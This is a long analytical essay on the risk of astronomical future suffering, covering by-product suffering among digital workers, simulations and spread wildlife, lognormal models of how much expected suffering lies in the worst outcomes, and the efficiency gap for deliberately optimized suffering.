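A civilization that has spread beyond Earth could also combine cheap production, powerless victims and indifference. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three ways this might happen.

Such a civilization would need a huge amount of computation, and digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run as software, might do some of it. Their owners could put astronomical numbers of them to work. This scenario assumes that software can be conscious, that minds able to do the work can also suffer, and that preventing the suffering would take more resources than the owners are willing to spend. The harm is unlikely if workers that don't suffer are easy to design.

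Scientists might also run simulations so detailed that the creatures inside them feel pain. A civilization that wanted to know what aliens it might meet could simulate the evolution of life on many planets, with countless generations of animals starving and eating each other. This scenario assumes that a very detailed simulation gives better answers than a coarse one, and that such detail is enough to produce real experience. The scientists would have a reason to leave the suffering in, because removing it would make the simulation less accurate.

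Finally, settlers might spread wildlife, either by making other planets habitable or by sending out microbes from which animals could evolve. If nobody protected the animals, the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history would be repeated on other planets. This assumes that the settlers value wild nature for its own sake, since digital minds would use the same resources more efficiently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people, farm animals and wild animals all spread into space. In their model, this future is good on balance if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. The amount of suffering would increase under either weighting.

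All three scenarios require only indifference to suffering, which makes them more probable than if someone had to want it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents whose values differ from ours are much more likely to be indifferent to what we care about than to want the exact opposite, because the range of possible goals is vast.

The same indifference limits how severe the suffering gets. A digital worker's owner would design it to work, and would devote computing power to pain only where pain helped with the task or was too expensive to remove. An owner might even reduce the suffering if it made the worker less productive. The same hardware could produce far more suffering if someone used it to run minds built only to suffer.

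By-product suffering is therefore likely but inefficient, though the total could still be large. If most civilizations that settle the galaxy would use workers that suffer, most of the suffering in the worst outcomes could come from ordinary indifference on an enormous scale.

### Whether it fades by default

Many people expect this kind of suffering to disappear without any special effort. Meat grown from cells could become cheaper than meat from farmed animals. Concern for others has also widened from family and tribe to all of humanity and, increasingly, to animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that future people may be willing and able to end familiar kinds of suffering, and that digital minds, which people could design to be happy, may largely replace biological ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially or end, but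 they note that meat consumption per person has been growing for over fifty years.

Forecasts of chicken farming give some support to both halves of that judgment. In a comment on *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, one group of forecasters describes several more decades of growth followed by a massive fall by 2122. They attribute the fall to meat alternatives and expect ethical concern to play only a minor role. But consumers may resist these alternatives. In experiments summarized by Animal Charity Evaluators (2026), people disliked lab-grown foods mainly because they saw them as risky, and trusted them least when the foods imitated natural ones.

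If factory farming ends because of cheaper technology rather than moral concern, that would be a poor guide to what will happen to digital workers. Cell-grown meat would help animals because producing meat does not require a mind, but some kinds of work might. If running a mind that suffers is the cheapest way to do a difficult task, cheaper computing would lead to more suffering minds. The outcome depends on whether a system can do such work without being able to suffer, which is not yet known.

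Future moral concern is also uncertain. People rarely relieve the suffering of wild animals today, and the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests three possible reasons: they don't care, they have other priorities (including leaving nature alone), or they fear making things worse. Better forecasting would remove only the third reason. Future societies might also lock in bad values before moral concern widens. If settlers leave for distant stars early, the distances would make it very hard to agree on reforms later.

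The case for focusing on worst-case outcomes is stronger if by-product suffering is likely to die out by default. Suppose it dies out in nine futures out of ten and continues on the same scale in the rest. The worst 1 percent of futures then contain a tenth of it. If it continues in only one future in two hundred, the worst 1 percent contain all of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk reasons this way in arguing that people should concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes because the ordinary ones may turn out fine without intervention. In *Factory farming*, 80,000 Hours expects the problem to get worse in the short term but guesses that working on it has little effect on the very long-term future. Anyone who doubts that indifference will fade has a reason to spend more on making people care about powerless beings.

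## Future suffering as a product of factors

The total suffering of digital workers would depend on how many of them there are, what share of them suffer, how badly and for how long. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and multiplying several uncertain numbers gives a result more uncertain than any one of them. Baumann's lognormal model in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* applies this idea to factors such as the degree of conflict and the distribution of values. In this model, the tail share depends only on σ, and Baumann leaves the size of σ open.

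### Why the factors multiply

Total suffering is the number of minds, times the share of them that suffer, times the average intensity of their suffering, times its average duration. If the population doubles and nothing else changes, the total doubles. This calculation requires a scale on which one pain can be twice as bad as another, which is debatable.

The four factors do not include the degree of conflict. Someone who multiplies by it as a fifth factor assumes that conflict increases suffering in proportion to what the other factors produce, for example because rival groups cut corners in how they treat the minds they create. Conflict might instead cause separate suffering, which would add to the product.

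Forecasts for the number of minds vary widely. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts and asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that digital minds would have the total welfare capacity of a billion humans five years after its creation and of a trillion humans after ten years, so a five-year error in timing would change the figure a thousandfold. Several participants pictured different paths, such as people stopping once they realized what they were making, digital minds copying themselves, or a catastrophe destroying the infrastructure. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, so the estimates may be too high.

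The other factors are no better known. A fifth of the experts who answered expected the welfare of digital minds to be negative on balance, while most expected it to be neutral or positive. Even if the balance were positive, the share who suffer would remain uncertain, since a billion miserable minds could exist alongside ten billion happy ones. On intensity, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds built differently from ours might have an even wider range of intensity.

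### From a product to a lognormal

Let x₀ be a starting amount of suffering and b₁ to bₘ the factors that multiply it. The total is

S = x₀ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₘ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log S = log x₀ + log b₁ + log b₂ + … + log bₘ.

According to the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal if none varies so much that it dominates the rest. So log S is approximately normal, and S itself is approximately lognormal. *Preparation and observation of jammed particles with power size distribution* (2024) gives this derivation, which goes back to Kolmogorov, for a solid that breaks repeatedly. Each break multiplies the size of a piece by a random fraction, so after many breaks the sizes are lognormal.

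The variances of the factors' logarithms add up to σ², so four equally uncertain factors give a σ only twice as large as a single factor would.

### How much the worst outcomes hold

To find the tail share, we weight each outcome by the suffering it contains. Let y be the natural logarithm of suffering, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The probability density of y is proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²), and the weighting multiplies it by e^y. Completing the square gives

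e^y × exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²) = e^(μ + σ²/2) × exp(−(y − μ − σ²)²/2σ²).

The right-hand side is a bell curve of the same width, with its center σ² higher, or σ standard deviations. The worst 1 percent of outcomes begin 2.33 standard deviations above the old center, which is 2.33 − σ standard deviations above the new one. The part of the new curve beyond that point is

tail share = Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ is the normal cumulative function, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives an equivalent formula for inequality of income, which also contains only σ. We therefore don't need to know how much suffering a typical future contains, or in what units to measure it.

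Half of the weighted curve lies above its new center, so outcomes more than σ standard deviations above the median account for half of expected suffering.

| σ | Worst 1% hold | Half the total lies in the worst | Average divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 16% of outcomes | 1.6 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.13% | 90 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.00003% | 270,000 |

At σ = 5, half of expected suffering comes from outcomes with a total probability of about 3 in 10 million. Anyone who plans around those outcomes must answer the objection that doing so is fanatical.

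Baumann's measures of tail dominance give different results at σ = 2. The Gini coefficient is 0.84, which passes his test, but the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 37 percent of expected suffering, which fails. Passing the Gini test requires a σ of about 1.63, at which the worst 1 percent account for 24 percent. The tests for the worst 1 percent and the worst 5 percent require 2.33 and 2.49, respectively.

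These values of σ are easier to judge as ranges. When σ is 2.33, 95 percent of outcomes lie between about a hundredth of the median and a hundred times the median, a 10,000-fold range. If a careful forecaster's 95 percent range is wider than that, the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for most of the expected suffering under a lognormal model.

### An example with five factors

Suppose there are five independent factors, and the standard deviation of each is half an order of magnitude. A forecaster would then be 95 percent sure that each factor lies between a tenth and ten times the best guess. That much uncertainty seems modest for quantities like the number of digital minds that will ever exist.

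Half an order of magnitude is 1.15 in natural logarithms, so with five factors σ is 1.15 × √5, or about 2.57. The worst 1 percent of outcomes then account for about 60 percent of expected suffering, and the worst 0.5 percent account for half. With four factors, the worst 1 percent account for 49 percent, so the model narrowly fails the test.

The number of factors is partly arbitrary. We could split duration into how long a civilization lasts and how much of that time each mind spends in pain. If we then gave each part the same half order of magnitude of uncertainty, σ would rise even though we had learned nothing new about the future. A valid split has to divide the original uncertainty between the parts.

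The least certain factor usually affects the tail share most. If one of the five factors has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and the others keep theirs, the tail share is 97 percent. Learning that factor's exact value would lower the share to 49 percent, whereas learning the exact values of the other four would lower it only to 87 percent. Someone who wants to know whether worst cases dominate should therefore study the least certain factor first.

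These figures are for outcomes, and the share is lower for world states. If two of the five factors are still unknown once society has settled down, a world state's expected suffering averages over them. The other three factors give a σ of 1.99, and the worst 1 percent of world states account for 37 percent of total expected suffering.

### Baumann's six orders of magnitude

Baumann doubts that expected suffering spans more than about six orders of magnitude across world states. To turn this guess into a σ, we have to decide what "spans" means, since a lognormal has no highest or lowest value.

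- If the six orders cover 95 percent of world states, σ is 3.52 and the worst 1 percent hold about 88 percent of expected suffering.
- If they cover three standard deviations either side of the median, σ is 2.30 and the share is 49 percent.
- If they cover four standard deviations either side, which leaves out one world state in 16,000, σ is 1.73 and the share is about 27 percent.

So the guess is compatible with strong tail dominance and with none. Baumann seems to have nearly all world states in mind, which favors the wider coverage and the lower share. That would also fit his conclusion that worst cases deserve a significant part of available resources, but not all of them. Still, it is uncomfortable that the result depends so much on how one reads a single word. Picking a σ in the middle doesn't settle this, because uncertainty about σ makes the tail heavier.

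### When the factors move together

The calculation so far assumes that the factors are independent, which is unlikely. A civilization that expands aggressively and cares little about its workers might be large, long-lived and cruel all at once. Other factors could be negatively correlated, since a society in constant conflict may destroy itself early, and minds that suffer intensely may use resources that could have supported more minds.

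For n factors with the same spread s, where every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of logarithms is

σ² = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the five factors above have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, σ rises to 3.82 and the tail share to about 93 percent. A correlation of −0.1 lowers σ to 1.99 and the share to about 37 percent. The lowest pairwise correlation that all five factors can share is −0.25, at which the product does not vary.

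The formula treats the correlation as equally strong in ordinary and extreme futures, which need not be true. De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty*, prove that losses can look independent up to some threshold and move perfectly together beyond it, even if their overall dependence is arbitrarily small. They apply this to credit risk, but the result concerns any set of uncertain quantities.

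Even a slight correlation between factors can greatly increase expected suffering and concentrate it in the worst outcomes. Suppose suffering is the product of five factors, each of which normally equals 1 and has a 1 percent chance of being 10. If the factors are independent, expected suffering is 1.09⁵, or about 1.54, and the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 13 percent of it. Now suppose that in one future out of 10,000 a single cause pushes all five factors to 10 together, and that separate jumps are slightly rarer, so each factor still has a 1 percent chance of being 10 overall. The correlation between any two factors is now only 0.01, which would be hard to notice in data, but expected suffering rises to 11.5 and the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 88 percent of it.

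*Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) derives how a given correlation limits this kind of hidden tail for particular distributions, including yes-or-no losses like the jumps in the example. We have no correlation to measure for future suffering, but we can ask whether any one event, such as a cruel regime gaining permanent control of a civilization that then expands, would push every factor in the same direction. If so, the independent model underestimates the tail's share, however small the chance of that event seems.

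### A model with factors between 0 and 1

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how hard it is to reach a very good future. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One factor near 0 makes the product small even if the others are high. In their example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021.

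Suppose a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. As N grows, the average of the factors stays at 0.5, but the expected product, 2^(−N), shrinks toward zero. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. A future better than 75 percent of the others scores only 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent scores 0.48. Forethought compares this to individual wealth, which roughly follows a lognormal distribution, so people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most.

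A product of factors between 0 and 1 is never negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which settlers spread suffering wild animals across many planets. Allowing negative factors does not solve the problem, because two negative factors have a positive product. A society that was both cruel and hostile would then be rated as good.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) focuses on making good futures better rather than on avoiding futures that are bad on balance. MacAskill accepts that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on what work is feasible. But he suspects that improving good futures generally matters more, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. The toy model can't support this view because it includes no bad futures.

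The model is more useful here if it describes suffering alone, with 0 for none and 1 for the worst possible amount. A single factor near 0 then keeps the total low, so the worst futures are as hard to reach as the best ones are in the original version. With five uniform factors, the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 12 percent of expected suffering. With ten factors they account for 32 percent, and it takes fifteen for them to account for more than half.

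For the same model, the lognormal formula predicts a tail share of 46 percent, almost four times the true figure. The natural logarithm of a uniform factor has a standard deviation of 1, so five factors give a σ of 2.24. The formula overestimates the share because the logarithm of such a factor can be very negative but never above 0, so most of the spread comes from futures with almost no suffering. A forecaster who decides that a factor could be a thousand times lower than the best guess widens σ without adding any terrible futures. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately how far above the best guess each factor could be.

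The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its extremes. *Extreme deviations and applications* shows that, for a broad class of factors, the far tail of a product of a few of them comes from cases in which all the factors are large by about the same amount. The thickness of the tail then depends on how likely each factor is to be that large, which cannot be learned from a bell curve fitted to ordinary outcomes. If the factors have thin tails, the product has a thinner tail than a lognormal.

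Real tails can also be thicker than a lognormal's. In the cost data that *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound* (2022) examines, a lognormal with a σ of 1.24 fits low and middling costs but not the highest ones. The proposed explanation is that once a cost passes a certain level, it goes through further rounds of multiplication and never falls below where it started. Suffering could behave similarly if a society that became cruel enough could only get worse. This is speculative, but if it happened, the lognormal would underestimate the chance of extreme suffering.

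### Physical ceilings

The closest precedent for this sort of calculation is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy as a product of seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Researchers had mostly used a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) replaced these guesses with ranges.

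"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first illustrates the effect of uncertainty with an invented example. The chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. When the uncertainty in each factor is included, the galaxy has a 21 percent chance of being empty. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a smaller number of crowded galaxies account for much of that average.

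With ranges based on current science, the average number of civilizations is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Under the distributions Sandberg and colleagues chose, the highest 1 percent of values account for about nine-tenths of the average. All seven factors have upper limits, so the average of a product of capped factors can be extremely concentrated in its highest values if the factors are uncertain enough.

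A cap on a single factor still greatly reduces how much its highest values contribute to the average. In the model by Sandberg and colleagues, a civilization stays detectable for between 100 and 10 billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The top 1 percent of those lifetimes account for only 17 percent of the average. If lifetimes followed a lognormal with the same spread in its logarithm, the top 1 percent would account for 99.9 percent. Sandberg and colleagues also found that seven factors were too few to produce a lognormal. In their model, the share of suitable planets on which life begins is nearly always close to 0 or close to 1, so the logarithm of the result looks like a mixture of two bell curves.

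Sandberg and colleagues could sample from estimates that dozens of researchers had published for the Drake equation. These differed by 11 orders of magnitude and gave a rough measure of experts' collective uncertainty. No comparable set of estimates exists for the factors behind future suffering. The figures of half an order of magnitude in the five-factor example are assumptions that aren't based on data.

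The effect of a ceiling on total suffering depends on how far the ceiling lies above the median. The tail shares below are for σ = 3, with suffering set to the ceiling in every future that would have exceeded it.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the median | Worst 1% hold |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% |
| None | 75% |

Baumann mentions the argument that most futures contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so some outcomes could be many orders of magnitude worse. He isn't convinced that this makes the future different from other cases, because deaths in war also span many orders of magnitude. The gap between typical and worst outcomes does look large if a typical future stays on Earth, since Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

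If a typical future already fills a large part of those galaxies, it is much closer to the ceiling, and the tail share may be as low as in the first row. People who expect humanity to spread through space by default should therefore expect far more suffering in total, but a smaller share of it in the worst outcomes. They would have less reason to focus on the worst 1 percent of futures and more reason to care how ordinary large civilizations treat their members.

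Computation and energy would limit the number of digital minds even before anyone leaves Earth. One respondent to Caviola and Saad estimated that a digital mind needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion of them would need 10²⁷. Other respondents said energy would become a limit only once there were very many digital minds. Better hardware and software would raise these limits, so the limits may delay the largest populations rather than rule them out.

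### When suffering adds up instead

Different kinds of suffering in the same future add together. A future may contain wild animals, farmed animals and digital workers. The suffering of each group is a separate product of factors, and a low figure for one does not reduce the others.

Suppose every future contains the same fixed amount of suffering, for example among wild animals that nobody will ever help, plus an uncertain amount that follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2. If the fixed part equals the average of the uncertain part, the worst 1 percent of futures account for about 19 percent of expected suffering, compared with 37 percent without the fixed part. The lower figure matters for decisions only if someone can reduce the fixed part. Otherwise, the relevant figure is still 37 percent.

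Addition also comes in when we are unsure what each world state leads to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* compares two projects, one that seems to spare a billion beings from suffering and another that seems to spare a thousand. If there is a 10 percent chance that the second project also spares a billion, its expected effect is about 100 million, and the gap shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of ten. Even if the first project seems to spare 10⁵⁰ beings, the gap is still about a factor of ten, as long as the second has a 10 percent chance of sparing as many.

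To apply this to world states, suppose the worst 1 percent produce a million units of suffering each and every other state appears to produce 1 unit. If the appearances are accurate, the worst 1 percent account for 99.99 percent of expected suffering. If each ordinary state instead has a 10 percent chance of turning out as bad as the worst ones, the share of the worst 1 percent falls to 9 percent. That share is 50 percent if the chance is 1 percent, and 91 percent if the chance is 0.1 percent. Baumann may have had this in mind when he mentioned unknown s-risks in his guess of six orders of magnitude, since an apparently harmless society could be heading for a disaster that nobody has thought of.

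Ten percent seems high for most ordinary states. The Center on Long-Term Risk supports such figures by pointing to how little we understand about cosmology, consciousness and decision theory. But much of that confusion affects good and bad societies alike. If insects or simple programs turn out to be conscious, or if the universe contains many copies of us, suffering in both kinds of state may grow by a similar proportion, leaving the ratio between them roughly unchanged. The Center allows for this by saying that the argument does not apply where we are unsure of a hypothesis but rightly confident about the difference it makes. The gap does narrow if there is a real chance that a society that looks decent will later produce suffering on the worst scale.

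## Optimized suffering and the size gap

Optimized suffering is suffering produced deliberately and as efficiently as the available resources allow. By-product suffering is inefficient because most of the energy that runs a digital worker goes into its job. If minds built to suffer produce far more suffering per unit of energy than minds that suffer while doing something useful, futures that contain them could account for most expected suffering even if those futures are very improbable. There is little direct evidence about the size of this gap.

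### Hedonium and dolorium

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, compared minds by how much feeling they produce per unit of energy. His blog post imagines computers so efficient that they can emulate an animal's nervous system on a fraction of the energy the animal uses. With such computers, somebody could look for the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per joule, which he named hedonium, and the one that produces the most pain per joule, which he named dolorium. (*Hedonium*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits him with both words.)

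Shulman writes H for the pleasure per joule that hedonium yields and D for the pain per joule that dolorium yields. By default, he assumes "by symmetry" that H equals D.

Human experience seems to count against this, because the worst pains feel stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from a single mating, so a deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who credit Shulman with the ideas, add that animals flee pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so they have less time to learn from pain and it needs to be more intense. Pleasure also has to wear off, since an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. None of these constraints would apply to a mind designed from scratch.

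Other writers disagree about the symmetry. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, finds happiness and suffering fairly symmetric as algorithms, but denies that equally strong pleasures and pains have equal moral weight. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are not opposite ends of one scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* objects that Shulman's post never justifies the words "by symmetry".

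The dispute matters a great deal for whether the future is good on balance, but much less for expected suffering, which counts only suffering and so needs no exchange rate between pleasure and pain. Expected suffering depends more on the multiplier M, the ratio of D to the suffering per joule of an ordinary by-product mind. Even if H equals D, M could be 10 or 10 million.

### Opposed aims

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the efficiency gap to judge whether settling space would be good. They call minds that people might create for labor, research or entertainment "sentient tools". A tool's maker would choose whatever number of minds, with whatever feelings, did the job most cheaply. Someone who wanted to create happiness or misery would instead choose the number of minds that yielded the most experience and make each one as happy or as miserable as possible. They think this might produce happiness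 or misery orders of magnitude more efficiently, and conclude that optimized minds would matter more to the value of settling space than the incidental feelings of tools.

The next question is which sort of optimized mind future agents would want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call an agent's aims parallel to ours if it wants what we would want after careful reflection, orthogonal if it wants things we are neutral about, and anti-parallel if it values exactly what we consider harmful. An AI that wants only paper clips has orthogonal aims, because it has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paper clips. They expect moral reflection to push future agents toward parallel aims. Because the range of possible aims is vast, they expect the rest to be mostly orthogonal, so far more resources would go into optimized happiness than into optimized suffering.

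Even if they are right, most suffering could still come from the rare agents with opposed aims. Suppose the agents in charge share our concerns in half of all futures and spend 10 percent of resources on optimized happiness. In nearly all the others they are indifferent, and 10 percent of resources run workers that suffer. In one future in a thousand they are hostile and spend 10 percent on optimized suffering. Let M be 1,000 for both happiness and suffering, and let 1 unit be the suffering that would result if all resources ran suffering workers. Expected happiness is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 units. Expected suffering is about 0.05 units from the workers and 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.1 units from the hostile futures. Expected happiness is more than 300 times expected suffering, but the hostile futures still account for two-thirds of the suffering.

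So knowing only that optimized suffering is "much rarer" does not settle the matter. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call it fairly unlikely that a large fraction of future aims would be opposed to ours, which could mean a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion. The argument that opposed aims are rare because so many aims are possible is strong only if agents get their aims at random, but a person who hates somebody finds out what the victim wants and aims at the opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic and vengeful wishes exist today, though they think most human concern for others is positive. People can also make others suffer without having opposed values, since a threat may serve a selfish purpose.

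### The break-even probability

Some invented numbers show how rare optimized suffering can be and still matter. Suppose by-product suffering has a probability of 50 percent and takes up 10 percent of a civilization's resources. In the same units as before, it contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to expected suffering. Optimized suffering has probability p and takes up 1 percent of resources, so it contributes p × 0.01 × M. The two are equal when

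p = 0.05 / (0.01 × M) = 5/M.

The break-even probability is 5 in 1,000 if optimization multiplies suffering a thousandfold, and 5 in a million if it multiplies suffering a millionfold. If the multiplier is below 5, optimized suffering would contribute less than by-product suffering even if it were certain to happen.

The share of expected suffering that comes from optimized minds is pM/(pM + 5), which gives these figures:

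| Probability of optimized suffering | M = 100 | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 67% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 17% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 17% |

Two people who agree that the probability is one in 10,000 can still disagree about tail dominance, because optimized suffering accounts for a small part of expected suffering if M is 1,000 but nearly all of it if M is a million.

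The share of resources devoted to optimized suffering matters as much as M, because the two are multiplied together. One percent of a civilization's resources is a lot to spend on misery. If the people responsible controlled only a millionth of all resources, the break-even probability for M = 1,000,000 would rise from 5 in a million to 5 percent. For M = 1,000 there would be no break-even probability, because optimized suffering would contribute at most a fiftieth as much as by-product suffering.

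With the original figures, a future with optimized suffering contains M/10 times as much suffering as one with by-product suffering. Even at M = 1,000,000, the factor is 100,000, so Baumann's guess of six orders of magnitude across world states still allows a very large multiplier.

### Where a thousandfold gap could come from

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their "orders of magnitude" on how the human body uses energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, only part of that goes into conscious experience, and only part of that into peak experiences. They don't estimate the last two fractions. If each were a tenth, peak experience would use 0.2 percent of the body's energy, and a device that produced nothing else would be 500 times as efficient as a person at producing it.

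The 20 percent should not apply to digital workers, because a software mind has no muscles or gut to feed. That leaves a factor of 100. Better computer chips don't widen the gap, since a civilization would presumably run its workers on them too.

The remaining factors are what share of a worker's computing goes to feeling anything, how much of the time it is in pain, and how bad the pain is. Only the last has any survey evidence.

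Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, proposed that the most intense pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones, and that ordinary pain ratings compress this very long tail. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tested the idea on 97 adults recruited through an online job platform. Respondents recalled their most painful and second most painful experiences, rated each on a slider from 0 to 10, and wrote how many times worse the top one was. They did the same for pleasure. The median answer was 2 for both.

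For pain, 86 percent of respondents described a bigger gap in words than their slider ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use such scales fairly evenly up to about 8, then squeeze a much wider range into the last two points. They conclude that human experience spans at least a hundredfold range, since that takes only six or seven doublings.

The sample is small, and people tend to give round numbers like 2 when asked "how many times" about something they have never counted. A more serious problem is that the multiplier M compares optimized suffering with the average suffering of a by-product mind, not the worst pain with the mildest. That average includes the by-product mind's bad moments.

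Suppose the painful moments of a by-product mind follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the survey answers better than a normal one, and an optimized mind stays permanently at the intensity the by-product mind reaches in one painful moment out of a thousand. With σ = 1, the optimized mind suffers 13 times as intensely as the by-product mind does in its average painful moment. With σ = 2 the ratio is 65, and with σ = 3 it is about 118, which is nearly the maximum. At higher values of σ the ratio falls, because rare agonies pull up the average. Under any distribution, an intensity reached in a thousandth of moments can be at most 1,000 times the average.

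So the peaks of human suffering can plausibly account for a factor of tens or perhaps a hundred. If a worker also devotes a tenth of its computing to experience and is in pain a tenth of the time, an intensity factor of 13 gives M = 10 × 10 × 13 = 1,300. The two tenths are guesses, but a thousandfold gap doesn't require exotic assumptions.

One way to reach a millionfold gap is to make the minds smaller. If each mind counts in proportion to the square root of its number of neurons, as in one version of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, dividing one large brain into many small ones raises the total weight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a nematode worm about 300, so the neurons of one human brain could make some 285 million worms, which together would count for about 17,000 times as much as the human. Combined with the other factors, this takes the gap, M, above 20 million.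 Nearly all of it comes from a contestable rule for counting very simple minds, and a worm may not suffer at all.

By-product minds might also suffer more than these estimates assume, which would shrink the gap. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that very intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive, so competition could favor it again among future minds, perhaps up to the maximum in beings designed to be maximally motivated. If pain is the best motivator, an indifferent owner has a reason to produce a great deal of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, by contrast, think owners could remove most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity, in which case even slight concern for the workers would make by-product suffering very small.

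### Heavy tails in value per unit of resource

Another argument for a large multiplier starts from how resources are used rather than from brains. Forethought argues that some uses achieve far more value than others with the same resources. City sizes and scientific citations follow heavy-tailed distributions, and the value of different health programs in poor countries seems to as well. The value of experiences may too. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, which, taken literally, makes those seconds tens of millions of times as valuable as ordinary ones. Forethought doubts that he would have made the trade.

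On any moral view that adds up value across space and time, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit of resource, and the best possible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. Forethought gives the example of a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If value is heavy-tailed across the possible arrangements, almost every other use of the same matter achieves only a small fraction as much. The same reasoning applies to suffering. Some arrangement must produce the most suffering per unit of resource, and a civilization that filled its territory with copies of it would contain vastly more suffering than one that merely mistreated its workers.

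But the same reasoning makes that future less probable. Forethought concludes that a society would reach the best arrangement only by aiming for it deliberately, because the target is so narrow. The worst arrangement is an equally narrow target. Somebody who tortures out of hatred wants particular victims to suffer, so a sugar cube in agony would not satisfy them. An agent would seek the most efficient arrangement only if it valued suffering as such and added it up impartially, as a utilitarian adds up happiness. There may be far fewer agents like that than cruel ones.

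So the probability should fall as the multiplier rises. Suppose one future in a thousand contains hateful agents with M = 100, and one in ten million contains agents who maximize suffering, with M = 1,000,000. If either kind uses 1 percent of resources, each contributes 0.001 units of expected suffering. If by-product suffering contributes 0.05 units, the two kinds together account for about 4 percent of the total. Pairing the higher probability with the higher multiplier would wrongly raise their share to 99.5 percent.

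Some writers make the stronger claim that value follows a power law across the things people might create. A distribution can have a heavy tail without following a power law. Power laws often come from processes in which size leads to further growth, as when well-connected people attract more connections, and it is hard to see what similar process would apply to possible arrangements of matter.

Forethought adds that certainty about the heavy tail is unnecessary, because anyone who gives some probability to a heavy-tailed distribution of value per unit of resource ends up with a heavy tail in expectation. If M has a 90 percent chance of being 100 and a 10 percent chance of being 1,000,000, its average is about 100,000. The break-even probability is then 5 in 100,000, even though M is most likely 100.

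This result depends on the unit of suffering. The calculation fixed a worker's suffering at 1 and let the optimized mind's suffering vary. If we instead fix the optimized mind's suffering at 1, the worker's is one-hundredth with 90 percent probability and one-millionth otherwise, or 0.009 on average. The break-even probability is then 4.5 percent, about 900 times higher, even though the beliefs about M are the same.

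Measuring both minds against something familiar, such as the pain of a broken leg, would remove the ambiguity. Forecasters would also have to decide what they are uncertain about. If they know roughly how badly workers would suffer but not how much worse an optimized mind could feel, the lower break-even probability is right. If their uncertainty is mostly about whether workers would suffer noticeably, the higher one is closer to right.

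### Units, intensity and cost

In a reply to Shulman, Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that such measurements have a clear meaning. He asks the reader to compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride. We could name units of fear and pride the "fearon" and the "pridon", but until someone says what counts as one of each, nobody can work out which takes more joules to produce. He thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain.

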